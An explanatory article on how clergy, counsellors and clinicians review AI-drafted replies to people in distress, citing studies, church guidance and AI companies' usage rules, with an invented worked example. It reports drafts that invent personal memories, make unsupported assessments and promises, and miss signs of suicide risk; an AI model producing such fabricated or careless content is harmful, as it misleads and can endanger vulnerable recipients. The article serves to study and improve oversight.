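# Human review of AI-drafted messages in pastoral care, counselling and other sensitive personal communication

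## What is an AI-drafted personal message, and what is human review for?

Pastors, counsellors, doctors and others who answer personal messages as part of their work now answer some of them with help from a language model, the type of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT. Typically, someone who is grieving, ill or at odds with their family sends a message, and the model drafts a reply. An AI draft is a message that a language model writes for a named person to send under their own name. In human review, the professional reads and checks the draft, then decides whether to send it unchanged, edit it or discard it.

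Shaw's *5 ways pastors can use AI in ministry today* describes how some pastors use AI when someone writes to them midweek and they are stretched. The AI helps them organise what they want to say, find relevant Scripture and draft a response, which they then shape "in their own voice". Shaw is a pastor and also directs church marketing at Gloo, a church-technology company, so her article is better evidence of what advocates have in mind than of how well pastors shape the drafts.

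### From incoming message to sent reply

Hospitals offer the best-documented version of the workflow. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at an academic hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians were answering patient portal messages, which patients and clinics exchange through a secure website or app. The software sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medication or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, a fixed set of instructions for the model. The software sent the prompt to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft and chose whether to start from the draft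 or from a blank reply. Clinicians could not send a draft directly. They also could not see the prompts, so a doctor who found a draft oddly slanted could not check the instructions behind it.

A pastor usually works with much simpler tools. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026), a survey with 509 responses from church leaders, found that ChatGPT was the dominant tool, at 84%. A general chatbot like this has no patient chart to draw on and works from whatever the pastor types or pastes in, which may be only the incoming message.

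Suppose a woman writes to her pastor a month after her father's funeral to say that she is not sleeping and her brother will not return her calls. The pastor knows that the brother and father had not spoken for years, that her mother died in 2023, and that last Sunday the woman said she could not bear one more person telling her to rest. None of this is in her message. A model could easily draft a kind, sensible reply that advises rest and suggests she lean on her mother, and a stranger would find nothing wrong with it.

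One exchange that the Groningen team published shows how much a sender can add. A patient who had had stomach flu was going to send in a stool sample. The draft was two sentences stating that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, so it would be best to wait until then. The clinician opened with sympathy, named the test, advised waiting four weeks, explained what might follow if the value came back high, and wished the patient well.

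### Four purposes of review

The most obvious purpose of review is to catch factual and safety errors, such as a wrong dose or advice to wait when a symptom is urgent. The Groningen hospital blocked direct sending of AI drafts for this reason.

Reviewers also fit the message to the person, since an accurate reply can still be wrong for its reader at that time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a reply in which the physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient in the second. The first paragraph was presumably accurate, but it would have suited many other patients equally well.

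Human review also matters for responsibility, because someone has to answer for the message if it does harm, and a language model cannot. A named sender gives the recipient a person to go back to.

Finally, review is supposed to make the message the sender's own. In its discussion of AI and human autonomy in general, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation) from authenticity, which means having values and motives that are really one's own. A counsellor may be competent to judge that a draft is harmless even if it doesn't express anything she thinks or feels about the client.

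In practice, a review can serve one of these purposes and not another. If the Groningen clinician had corrected only the waiting time, the reply would have met the clinician's medical standard but offered no sympathy to someone who had been ill. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes roughly the reverse in a primary care study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, where physicians in the examples kept the drafts' pleasantries and made substantive edits. This is a reasonable way to protect the patient from bad advice, but it means the AI wrote the kind words, which the patient might take for the most personal part of the message.

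A doctor who signs and sends an AI draft without reading it is still responsible for the message, but has checked nothing and so fulfils none of the other purposes of review. A pastor can rewrite every sentence of a draft in her own voice and still leave in the wrong date for the memorial service.

### Meaningful review, rubber-stamping and the errors in between

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, time and authority to change or reject the draft, and uses them. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement: people who oversee the systems it classes as high-risk must have "competence, training, and authority". Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the draft contained. Much real reviewing probably falls between the two. A locum doctor may know the medicine but not the patient. A church secretary may know the family well but have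 no authority to change what goes out under the pastor's name.

The number of changes a reviewer makes does not settle where the review falls on the scale. A counsellor who checks the date in a two-line appointment message against her diary and sends it unchanged has reviewed it properly, but one who always changes "Hello" to "Dear" and would have sent anything has not. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that one decision will rarely be enough to demonstrate over-reliance on a machine, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. A sender's assurance that they reviewed a message is also weak evidence. One AI draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* already ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it.

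Even conscientious people can end up rubber-stamping drafts. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied for decades how such people stop checking a machine's output, and four of their terms apply here.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pastor shows this bias when he remembers that the woman's brother and father were estranged, but still leaves in a line assuring her that her brother misses their father just as she does, because it sounds plausible.

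Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. After forty good drafts, a pastor might skim the next one and miss that it offers condolences for the wrong parent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, they are handling several tasks, and they are at the end of a shift. A pastor answering messages at eleven at night meets most of these conditions.

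A commission error is accepting something wrong in the AI's output, as when the pastor sends a draft suggesting that the woman talk to her mother, whose funeral the pastor conducted. An omission error is failing to notice that the AI left out something important. The woman ended her message by saying that she does not see the point of much any more, but the draft doesn't address this and the pastor never asks what she meant. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies both errors to psychologists and treats them as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist's judgement to the system.

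The literature does not separate these terms as clearly as the definitions suggest. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* counts both omission and commission errors among the results of complacency, while Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists understand automation bias, too, mainly as a matter of attention. Still, the distinction is useful to someone designing a check. The complacent pastor did not look closely, but the biased pastor knew the contrary fact and gave it too little weight, so telling him to read more slowly might not have helped.

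### Why a personal message is harder to check than a calculation

A reviewer of personal messages has no answer key to check a draft against. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, clinicians disagreed when assessing model-written replies because some providers try to diagnose and set out a full treatment plan by message, while others prefer to bring the patient in. The paper concludes that it is appropriate for the ideal response to vary with the provider and the organisation. The same difficulty arises in the Groningen example, where a lay reader cannot tell whether three weeks was a mistake or a defensible alternative to four.

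Laux and Ruschemeier find that even a numerical standard can leave room for judgment. In an example they borrow from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring system counts selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the best group's rate. The system picks 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, but the human overseer may still conclude that the process was fair. A letter of condolence has no numerical threshold, so it leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment.

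Tone is a separate difficulty, partly because a message can have the wrong tone without any one sentence being at fault. *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* reports a small Dutch experiment from December 2025, in which researchers gave four AI models a common chaplaincy scenario about a person keeping vigil beside their dying father and unsure how to be there. The models did relatively well at giving information, normalising emotions and offering reassurance. One reply even described the imaginary chaplain moving a little closer before speaking, which a reviewer would delete at once. The researchers' main criticism was that the models treated existential matters as problems to solve rather than experiences to live through and share with others. A reviewer who looks only for bad lines may miss this and approve the whole message. The experiment tested models that played the chaplain themselves,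 and the criticism is the researchers' own perception, but a draft for a chaplain to send could easily have the same fault.

Fluent drafts make this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into forming an alternative reading when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. The argument is about surgical decisions, but it seems at least as plausible for letters. A busy reviewer with a smooth draft and no standard to compare it with will tend to ask whether anything is wrong with it, when asking what they would have wanted to say would serve the recipient better.

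The worst fault in a personal message may be an omission, which is harder to notice than an error on the page. To find it, the reviewer has to go back to the incoming message and their own memory and work out what a good reply should contain, which is much of the work the draft seemed to save. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that, because of automation bias, a clinician can be expected to miss a finding that an AI system omits. On this account, the model's failures and the clinician's compound. This is a prediction about diagnosis, not a measurement of message review, but it fits a report in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A calm, warm draft may reassure its reviewer in much the same way.

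Better models should make fewer mistakes, but experiments in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggest that people detect a smaller share of a system's failures as it becomes more reliable. Reviewers would then be least ready for the errors that remain.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most direct evidence on AI drafts concerns clinicians answering patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 American studies, 35 of them on AI-drafted replies. Most of the 35 used simulated or de-identified messages, so they are better evidence of the drafts' quality than of how clinicians use them under normal working conditions. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

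There is less evidence on psychologists and counsellors. Van Zyl's paper is a commentary, and where direct evidence from psychology is lacking, it extrapolates from other fields, mainly medicine.

Surveys have measured how clergy use AI. In Barna's *New Research*, a December 2025 survey of 442 Protestant pastors in the United States produced with Gloo, 34% used AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, emails and document preparation. ChurchTechToday, whose survey partners promote the use of AI in churches, puts writing or editing emails and newsletters at 16% among recent AI-assisted activities. Neither publishes a figure for replies to someone in grief or trouble, where a mistake has very different consequences from one in a newsletter. Research on chaplaincy has mostly not examined AI-drafted messages. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*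 (2026) had Nordic chaplains build chatbots, and *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* starts from people's own use of chatbots for religious and spiritual self-care. Both focus on machines that talk to the person directly, with no chaplain reading the words first.

The medical findings about attention probably apply best to pastoral care and counselling, because complacency appears in both experts and novices and across quite different kinds of work. Findings about which errors reviewers catch apply less well. A doctor can compare a draft with the chart, but a pastor often has only memory to compare it with, and much of what matters in a pastoral reply was never recorded. The medical research also barely covers psychiatry, the specialty nearest to counselling, which supplied three of the 919 messages in the Groningen study.

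## What do churches, counselling bodies and AI companies ask of the person who sends the message?

A pastor unsure whether she is allowed to send an AI-drafted message to a grieving parishioner can consult her denomination, and a counsellor can consult his professional association. Both can also read the terms of the company whose model wrote the draft. Most of these bodies want a person to check what the AI produces, but far fewer mention personal messages, and hardly any explain what the check should involve.

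### Churches have said more about sermons than about letters

The best-known advice to clergy comes from Pope Leo XIV (2026), who urged priests in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026) reports that he was answering priests' questions in a private session after a public speech, so this was advice and not a rule of the church. He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without exercise, and that AI "will never be able to share the faith", which he sees as the purpose of a homily.

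Both reasons apply beyond sermons. A priest who stops writing his own letters to the bereaved presumably gets worse at it, and someone who writes to her priest when she is in trouble may want to see his faith at least as much as she does in a sermon. But Leo did not extend the advice to letters. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), he also wrote in a May 2026 encyclical that AI systems do not feel joy or pain or understand relationships as people do. That is a good reason not to let a machine console anyone by itself, but it does not settle how a priest may use a machine's draft.

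The Vatican had already addressed AI at length in *Antiqua et nova*, published in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The document distinguishes human from artificial intelligence and offers guidelines on using AI. Mobley (2025), writing in the journal *AI* before Leo's encyclical appeared, called *Antiqua et nova* the most comprehensive document on AI from any Christian group.

Other denominations have mostly kept to general principles. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons*, a report by NPR and Religion News Service, describes guidelines that urge caution and leave clergy to work out the details. The Southern Baptist Convention, for example, advises "the utmost care and discernment". Its ethics commission, the ERLC, has also produced a guide for churches that works through practical ministry scenarios. According to Michigan Public, the Church of Jesus Christ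 of Latter-day Saints probably comes closest to a rule on sermons, because it allows AI content with attribution. Leaders of other faiths told Deseret News (2026) that they hoped to learn from the Latter-day Saint policies but saw obstacles to copying them.

*AI for content creation, Part 1*, a national Church of England page, recommends ChatGPT for newsletters and social media posts. The Bishop of Leicester has gone further and accepted AI for writing sermons, according to The Spectator Australia's *Save us from the Gospel according to Grok* (2026). That is a mocking opinion column, so it may not give his view fairly.

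Christian Today's *Most pastors are using AI despite some concerns* reports on a 2026 study by Barna and the church-software company Pushpay, in which around 60% of church leaders said they used AI at least a few times a month and 24% said they never did. Emails were among the most common uses. Churchgoers seem to want more guidance. Church of God of Prophecy's *AI and the Church* (2026), a survey within one Pentecostal denomination, found that 87% wanted churches to develop clear ethical guidelines for AI in ministry. It also found that 69% supported using AI in newsletters, emails and announcements, and that respondents were more comfortable with AI that assists pastoral work than with AI that replaces it. A condolence letter that a model drafts and a pastor edits could be seen as either.

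### What churches mean by checking

Among the denominations, the United Reformed Church in Britain most clearly explains how to check an AI draft. Its *Generative AI* is non-binding guidance for ministers, staff and volunteers. It lists complex emails and letters among the useful things AI can draft. The user should then read the whole text, check facts and figures, adjust the tone to communicate "care, respect, and kindness", and consider whether the content suits its purpose and audience. The user remains responsible for the result. Before starting, the user should also ask whether the task needs a human conversation instead, which may be the most useful question for many pastoral messages.

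The Diocese of York, part of the Church of England, leaves each parish to decide how much checking to require. Its guide *Understanding PCC Responsibilities in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is for parochial church councils, which run parishes and whose members are legally charity trustees. It warns that automated email responders could mishandle pastoral issues and need human oversight. Its guidance on checking is mostly questions for councils to discuss, such as "What level of checking for accuracy do you expect of people?" Councils can also borrow examples from the diocese's own staff policy. This is reasonable for a small parish where nobody uses AI much, but a council that never holds the discussion will have no standard.

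Two bodies outside the denominations go into more detail. The AI Christian Partnership, a British group, developed guidelines with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion and piloted them with churches from four denominations. The guidelines explicitly cover pastoral ministry. Christian Today's *New guidance published to help churches use AI wisely* reports that they encourage churches to treat AI "as an intern, not an expert", to have a person check its output carefully, and to use AI mainly to critique or refine work, not to create it. A pastor who follows the last point writes a letter first and then asks the model for comments, so there is no AI draft to review.

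Exponential's *Pastors and AI* (2026), published by an American church-planting network, uses the same comparison with an intern but has the AI write first. It describes four questions church teams ask before they share anything: whether the text is accurate, whether it sounds like them, whether the timing is wise, and whether it fits their theology. It also suggests a thirty-day trial in which a church picks one repetitive task, requires human review, and measures the time saved and whether quality holds up. The trial does not include a count of the errors reviewers catch or miss, so a church could finish it without learning whether the review worked.

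These lists are better than a bare instruction to review, but all of them start from the AI's text. A reply to the bereaved woman could pass all four of Exponential's questions without addressing her remark that she doesn't see the point of much any more. The United Reformed Church's list is slightly better, since a minister who considers the audience may think about her again. But neither list includes rereading her message beside the draft, which would reliably show that the reply had missed her remark.

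### Privacy rules change what there is to review

Churches are firmer about what users enter into an AI tool than about the text it produces. The United Reformed Church tells users never to enter names, pastoral conversations, safeguarding concerns or health information, and suggests leaving out anything they would not tell a stranger. The Diocese of York warns that uploading names or pastoral notes can breach data protection law and safeguarding policies. Exponential reports that responsible churches keep personally identifiable information out of public tools, including names combined with counselling details or sensitive life circumstances.

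Taken literally, the United Reformed Church's rule stops a minister from pasting the woman's message into ChatGPT. He could instead ask for a letter to someone who lost a parent a month ago. The model would write about grief in general, and the minister would have to add the details about her mother, her estranged brother and her remark about being told to rest. Exponential's rule is looser, since a pastor might comply by removing her name. In a congregation of eighty people, though, an estranged brother and a recent funeral would identify her almost as well as her name would.

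The rules that best protect the recipient's privacy also produce the most generic drafts, which need more work from the reviewer. Exponential hopes that AI inside secure church databases will one day summarise a person's attendance, involvement and spiritual milestones before a pastor meets them. Such a database is unlikely to record informal conversations, such as what someone said at the door last Sunday.

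### Counselling bodies are still writing their rules

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) has announced that its updated Ethical Framework will cover AI. An article in its journal about the plan reports a survey in which 11.6% of practitioners had already used AI in their work, for example to research suggestions for client work, ask supervision questions and simulate counselling sessions. The examples do not include drafting messages to clients. In the survey, 66.4% of members worried about the accuracy of AI recommendations and 64.2% about data privacy.

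The article contains no rule about reviewing drafts, but one contributor gives advice on confidentiality that would limit their use. Katja Baghai-Ravary, a trauma therapist who uses AI in some client sessions, recommends that practitioners who want to explore the tools use their own problems rather than their clients', even with identifying details removed. A counsellor who followed this strictly could not give a model the client's message, and so could get little help drafting a reply. Her advice is about learning to use AI, and BACP has not adopted it as a standard.

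The article also mentions a warning from the American Psychological Association that chatbots which reinforce people's thinking without challenging it could put them at risk of harm. The warning was about chatbots that clients use directly, but a counsellor reviewing a draft could apply it too, because a reply that agrees with everything the client wrote may sound warm and still be bad counselling.

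### What the AI companies require

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closer than any of the churches to defining who is fit to review. Its *Usage Policy*, announced on 8 October 2026 and effective from 12 November, sets requirements for recommendations in eleven high-risk areas, including medicine. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it", before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The recipient of the recommendation "must be clearly told that AI was used to produce it".

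This covers the reviewer's knowledge and authority but not time, the third thing a meaningful review needs. A licensed, experienced doctor who is free to change every word may still not read the drafts if there are forty to clear before lunch. Anthropic also doesn't explain what the reviewer should do to make the review meaningful. An older Anthropic requirement called for review by a qualified professional "prior to dissemination". The new wording is stronger, but the company describes its high-risk requirements as unchanged since the previous policy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*.

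Whether the requirements apply depends on what the message does. The medical area includes assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition, so a counsellor who sends a client a model's suggestions for treating her panic attacks would have to review them and tell her that AI was involved. A message moving her appointment or giving general education about sleep or stress would be exempt. Religious care is not on the list, but a pastor's letter could still include medical advice. If a draft attributes the bereaved woman's sleeplessness to ordinary grief and tells her that she needn't see a doctor, it is arguably making a medical recommendation, which a pastor without medical training would not qualify to approve.

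Anthropic exempts "internal drafting" that is not the recommendation the person finally receives. The requirements cover a doctor who sends an AI draft untouched, but they seem not to cover one who reads the draft, closes it and writes her own advice. The exemption could cause trouble in cases between these two, because the policy does not define how much a doctor must change a draft before the advice counts as her own.

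OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November, forbid building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine "without human review". The policies define neither phrase. An earlier version applied more generally to providing such advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presented disclaimers of this sort as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users. That seems to be part of their purpose, though they can also protect patients.

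Another OpenAI document, the *Terms of Use* (2026), matters more to pastors, for most of whom ChatGPT is the usual tool. It covers individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users in those places and business customers have separate terms. Users must evaluate output for accuracy and appropriateness before sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate". This applies to any output, including a condolence letter, but the user decides what review is appropriate. The terms also prohibit using output about a person for purposes that could have a material impact on that person, such as medical decisions. A doctor with a personal ChatGPT account should therefore be wary of using it to answer patients, even if she reads the result carefully.

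The same document forbids users to represent output as "human-generated when it was not". A pastor in Ohio who signs an unedited ChatGPT letter "with love" is probably doing that, at least by implication. If he has rewritten half of it, this is much less clear. Search Engine Journal points out that Anthropic's new policy has no matching rule. The policy does ban submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" and making people believe they are talking to a human when they are not.

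The requirements that are specific enough to compare look like this:

| Source | Review | Who reviews | Disclosure | Consent and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Reformed Church | Read in full, check facts, adjust tone, consider audience | The user, who stays responsible | For significant work, the person responsible for it should know | No names, pastoral conversations or health details |
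| Diocese of York | Each parish council decides | Each parish council decides | Gives clear labelling as an example of honesty | Warns against entering names, contact details or pastoral notes |
| Exponential | Four questions before sharing | A person who owns the content | Transparency as an aim of church policy | No personally identifiable information in public tools |
| Anthropic | "Meaningfully review", in high-risk areas | Someone qualified in the field, with authority to change the output | Recipient must know, in high-risk areas | No sharing of personal information without consent |
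| OpenAI | Evaluate accuracy and appropriateness | The user, with human review "as appropriate" | No passing off output as human-generated | User must have the permissions needed for what they enter |

None of these five requires the sender to ask beforehand whether the recipient minds an AI draft. Even the United Reformed Church's transparency rule is mainly about colleagues. It applies to significant work such as reports, liturgy and public communications, and its examples don't include private letters.

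The rules are also hard to enforce. Anthropic can suspend an account, but it would have trouble telling whether a doctor read a draft before copying it into an email. Marks & Clerk ask whether contractual terms are enough, or whether governments need to regulate. A hospital has more control. The one in Groningen blocked direct sending, though its software could not make anyone read carefully. OpenAI tells users that its rules are no substitute for professional duties. For a British counsellor, that means turning to BACP, whose framework is unfinished.

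### Should AI draft pastoral messages at all?

Some clergy object to letting AI do the writing, so better review would not satisfy them. Most of their published arguments are about sermons, but several also apply to letters.

In one of the fuller versions of this argument, The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, says that Christ entrusts the pastoral office to a particular person, who cannot pass its central duties to anyone else. It cites Acts 6, in which the apostles appoint deacons to meet the early church's growing needs but keep prayer and the ministry of the word for themselves. It adds that pastors are formed by struggling with a text and with how to apply it to their own people. On this view, a tool that removes the struggle deprives them of that training. The theologian Brad East likewise told Michigan Public that the drudgery of sermon-writing is "part of the point".

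Paul Hoffman, a pastor in Rhode Island, raises another objection in the Michigan Public report when he asks whether AI knows about the miscarriage, the divorce or the abuse in a congregation. He is talking about sermons, but the question matters more for a letter to the person who had the miscarriage.

Defenders of AI drafting argue first that pastors are short of time. Shaw recalls a tired pastor who told her he wanted to use AI but couldn't work out how. She argues that pastors who use it well gain enough time to have a hard conversation without watching the clock. In her account, they still bring the voice and the care but "don't have to start from nothing". Some clergy similarly told Michigan Public that spending less time on preparation gives them more time at the bedside of someone who is dying. Shaw has a commercial interest, but the shortage of time is real, and without a draft some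 people might get a reply a week late, or none.

Her side also answers Hoffman that the pastor knows about the miscarriage, even though the model doesn't, and adds what matters when reshaping the draft. This works only if the pastor remembers to do it, and nothing in a smooth draft that omits the miscarriage will prompt them. The tired pastor Shaw describes is the most likely to let such a draft through.

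Acts 6 can support either side. The apostles delegated work to make time for what only they could do, and Shaw could say that she is recommending the same thing. The two sides disagree about whether composing the letter is more like the deacons' work or the apostles'. The case for delegation seems strong for a newsletter or a rota, but it is much weaker for the letter to the bereaved woman, because thinking about her and deciding what to say to her is already pastoral care. A pastor who saves twenty minutes on her letter to visit someone else has moved care from one person to another, which may be right but is not a gain in itself. Exponential insists that churches must deliberately redirect any time they save towards people, but it does not show that they do. The Gospel Coalition does not measure how drafting affects pastors either.

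Someone who receives a personal letter normally assumes that the sender wrote it, whereas mourners know that a set prayer read at a graveside comes from a book. This difference weakens another argument defenders might make, that clergy have always used other people's words and that a minister who reads a set prayer is not insincere. A. Trevor Sutton, a Lutheran pastor who broadly favours AI in ministry, warns in Christianity Today's *Pastors* (2023) that some people may take offence at AI-written personal messages, particularly on sensitive matters. He advises church leaders that if they would be unwilling to tell the church that ChatGPT composed something, they shouldn't use it.

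Churches that want a stricter rule have two obvious options. Subsplash, a church-technology company, advises them to prohibit AI from "generating pastoral care correspondence" but allow it for newsletters and event promotion, even though it sells AI tools itself. The word "generating" makes it somewhat unclear whether the ban covers a draft that the pastor then rewrites. The AI Christian Partnership's approach avoids this ambiguity because the pastor writes the message and the model only comments on it. This keeps the composing with the pastor, as The Gospel Coalition wants, and the model can still flag a clumsy phrase, but it gives up most of the time that Shaw hopes to save.

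## How is a draft to a person in distress checked before it is sent?

When the recipient is in distress, it is safer to start the check with what that person wrote than with the AI's draft, because the draft's worst fault may be something it leaves out. The checklists churches have published start with the draft. The invented example below takes one message through the whole check.

Claire is a pastor in the United States. On Saturday she took the funeral of Danny, who died of cancer at home after his sister Ruth had nursed him for five months. Claire met Danny twice, both times at his bedside. On Tuesday, at 9.40 in the evening, Ruth writes to her:

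> Hi Claire, thank you for Saturday. Danny would have laughed at the fuss. They've all gone home now and it's very quiet. His boots are still by the back door and I can't move them. Also the hospice bed is still here and I don't know who I'm supposed to call about it. Sorry to go on. I don't really see the point of things any more. Ruth

Claire is tired and pastes the message into a chatbot, which the privacy rules of several churches would forbid. It produces this draft:

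> Dear Ruth, Thank you for reaching out. I am so sorry for the loss of your beloved brother. I will always remember Danny's warm smile and the way he lit up the room at our church suppers. It is completely natural for the house to feel quiet, and there is no rush to move his boots. Take comfort in knowing that he is at peace and that you will be together again one day. The hospice will be glad to collect the bed if you give them a call. I'll come by later this week so we can sit and talk. You are in my thoughts and prayers. With love, Claire

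The draft is kind and covers nearly everything Ruth mentioned, so someone who read it without her message would probably approve it.

### Reread her message and list what the reply must address

Claire closes the draft, rereads Ruth's message and notes what a reply has to address: the quiet house and the boots, whom to call about the bed, and the last sentence. If the last sentence alarms her, as it should, she should stop checking and phone Ruth. The remaining checks still matter for anything she writes afterwards, and they give a pastor who skimmed past the sentence another chance to notice it.

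The reason to make this list first comes from research on what drafts get wrong. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) analysed 201 AI drafts at Ohio State University's medical centre. The drafts answered a varied set of real messages that analysts had picked from those sent to six primary care clinicians. The model was GPT-3.5, which is even older than the one used in Groningen, and staff had already revised its instructions several times. Two doctors recorded whether each draft showed a strength, a limitation, both or neither in each of five areas of good medical communication.

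| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 43.3% | 17.4% |
| Facilitating next steps | 36.3% | 19.4% |
| Delivering information | 21.4% | 44.3% |
| Gathering information | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| Responding to emotion | 4.5% | 8.5% |

Of the drafts, 26.4% had only strengths, 27.4% had only limitations, and 46.3% had both, so a good opening paragraph is weak evidence that the rest of a draft is good. Drafts that fell short on information most often failed to address what the patient needed to know. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft explained blood donation. A reviewer who wrote down the patient's question before reading the draft would probably notice that mismatch.

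The figures for emotion are low because the doctors rated an area only when it was relevant. They found 17 drafts that handled emotion inadequately and 9 that handled it well, too few for a firm conclusion. The two doctors also agreed only moderately, and they saw no more of the patient's chart than the model did.

Newer systems may draft better replies. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two systems the institution managed itself over those from the tool built into its records software. The biggest differences were in completeness and empathy. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the recommendations, and the paper concludes that a person must review replies before they are sent.

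### Test each fact, promise and belief

Claire now opens the draft and asks herself how she knows each statement is true. Danny never came to a church supper, and Claire never saw him light up a room. Ruth would know this at once and might then doubt the rest of the letter. Claire also doesn't know whether the hospice or an equipment company collects the bed.

The consolation has to be checked against Ruth's beliefs as well as Claire's. Claire believes that Ruth and Danny will meet again, so she can honestly write it. But after the funeral Ruth told her that she wasn't sure she believed it any more. A letter telling Ruth to take comfort in it could leave her feeling that she has failed at faith as well. "At peace" would be riskier still if Danny had died by suicide. Action Alliance's *The Role of Faith Community Leaders in Preventing Suicide*, an American guide from 2012, advises clergy to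 avoid emphasising that phrase in a eulogy after a suicide, because of the effect on others who may be at risk.

Claire has no time to visit Ruth this week. State of Maine's *Mental Health Awareness* (2023) advises people who support someone with thoughts of suicide not to commit to anything they are unwilling or unable to do. If Ruth stays home on Thursday and nobody comes, promising a visit will have done more harm than not mentioning one.

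Unsupported conclusions and promises are a known weakness of medical drafts. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied primary care messages from a large American hospital system, using 700 messages for their tests. News reports of this Dartmouth study usually mention six models and 146,000 patient conversations, but 144,000 of those conversations were training data. The researchers had clinicians' actual replies to 300 of the test messages. They paid clinicians to write replies, without time pressure, to the other 400, of which 100 were partly synthetic. They then used an AI classifier to sort the sentences of the replies and the drafts by theme.

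Medical assessments appeared in 89% of drafts from three small, unadapted models and 34% of clinicians' replies. Treatment plans appeared in 82% of drafts and 19% of replies. The researchers warn that this could lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment. Care coordination, which includes promises of future contact, was also more common in drafts (78%) than in replies (45%). The classifier made mistakes, particularly on assessments, but the gaps for assessments and treatment plans are too wide to be easily explained by those errors.

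These findings come from medicine, but Claire's draft has a similar fault. The phrase "It is completely natural" is a kind of diagnosis, because it treats Ruth's state as ordinary grief before anyone has asked her about it.

### Look for what is missing

Claire compares the draft with her list. The draft mentions the house, the boots and the bed, but it does not address "I don't really see the point of things any more."

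Many bereaved people say things like this without being suicidal, and Claire cannot tell from one sentence whether Ruth is. But the Action Alliance lists talk of feeling hopeless or having no reason to live among three signs that call for immediate action. The Archdiocese of Milwaukee's *Clergy and suicide prevention* adds that a warning sign means greater risk if it is new or seems related to a painful loss, and Ruth buried her brother three days ago.

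Some signs of suicide risk are indirect. SPRC's *The Role of the Clergy in Preventing Suicide* includes a clergy member's account of an unhappy man who asked whether God could forgive any sin and took his own life a few weeks later. A keyword search would miss that question, so the reviewer has to read the whole message with the person in mind.

Language models do miss such disclosures. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. An AI judge flagged at least one risky feature in 18% to 64% of the replies to posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, depending on the model. The main reason was inattention to what the person had disclosed. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts did not reliably help, but giving them a response protocol written with clinicians consistently lowered the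 risk. A church could put such a protocol into its chatbot's instructions, though somebody would still have to check its replies.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play clients and rate 829 replies from one open model. The model often failed to name the risk, and it became less likely to invite further conversation as the client disclosed more risk factors, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Both experiments tested models replying directly to the person, but a model drafting for a pastor receives the same words and could easily fail to address them too.

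Drafts also tend to leave out questions. In the Dartmouth study, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, against 2% of the small models' drafts. But the clinicians asked about symptoms in 79% of their replies to the partly synthetic messages, where they had ample time and a form with a box for such questions, and in only 5% of the replies they had really sent to patients. A rushed clinician may therefore not notice that a draft lacks a question they might not have asked themselves.

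The larger models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) answered only the 100 partly synthetic messages. They matched clinicians' questions about symptoms much better when their instructions said a good reply could include such questions.

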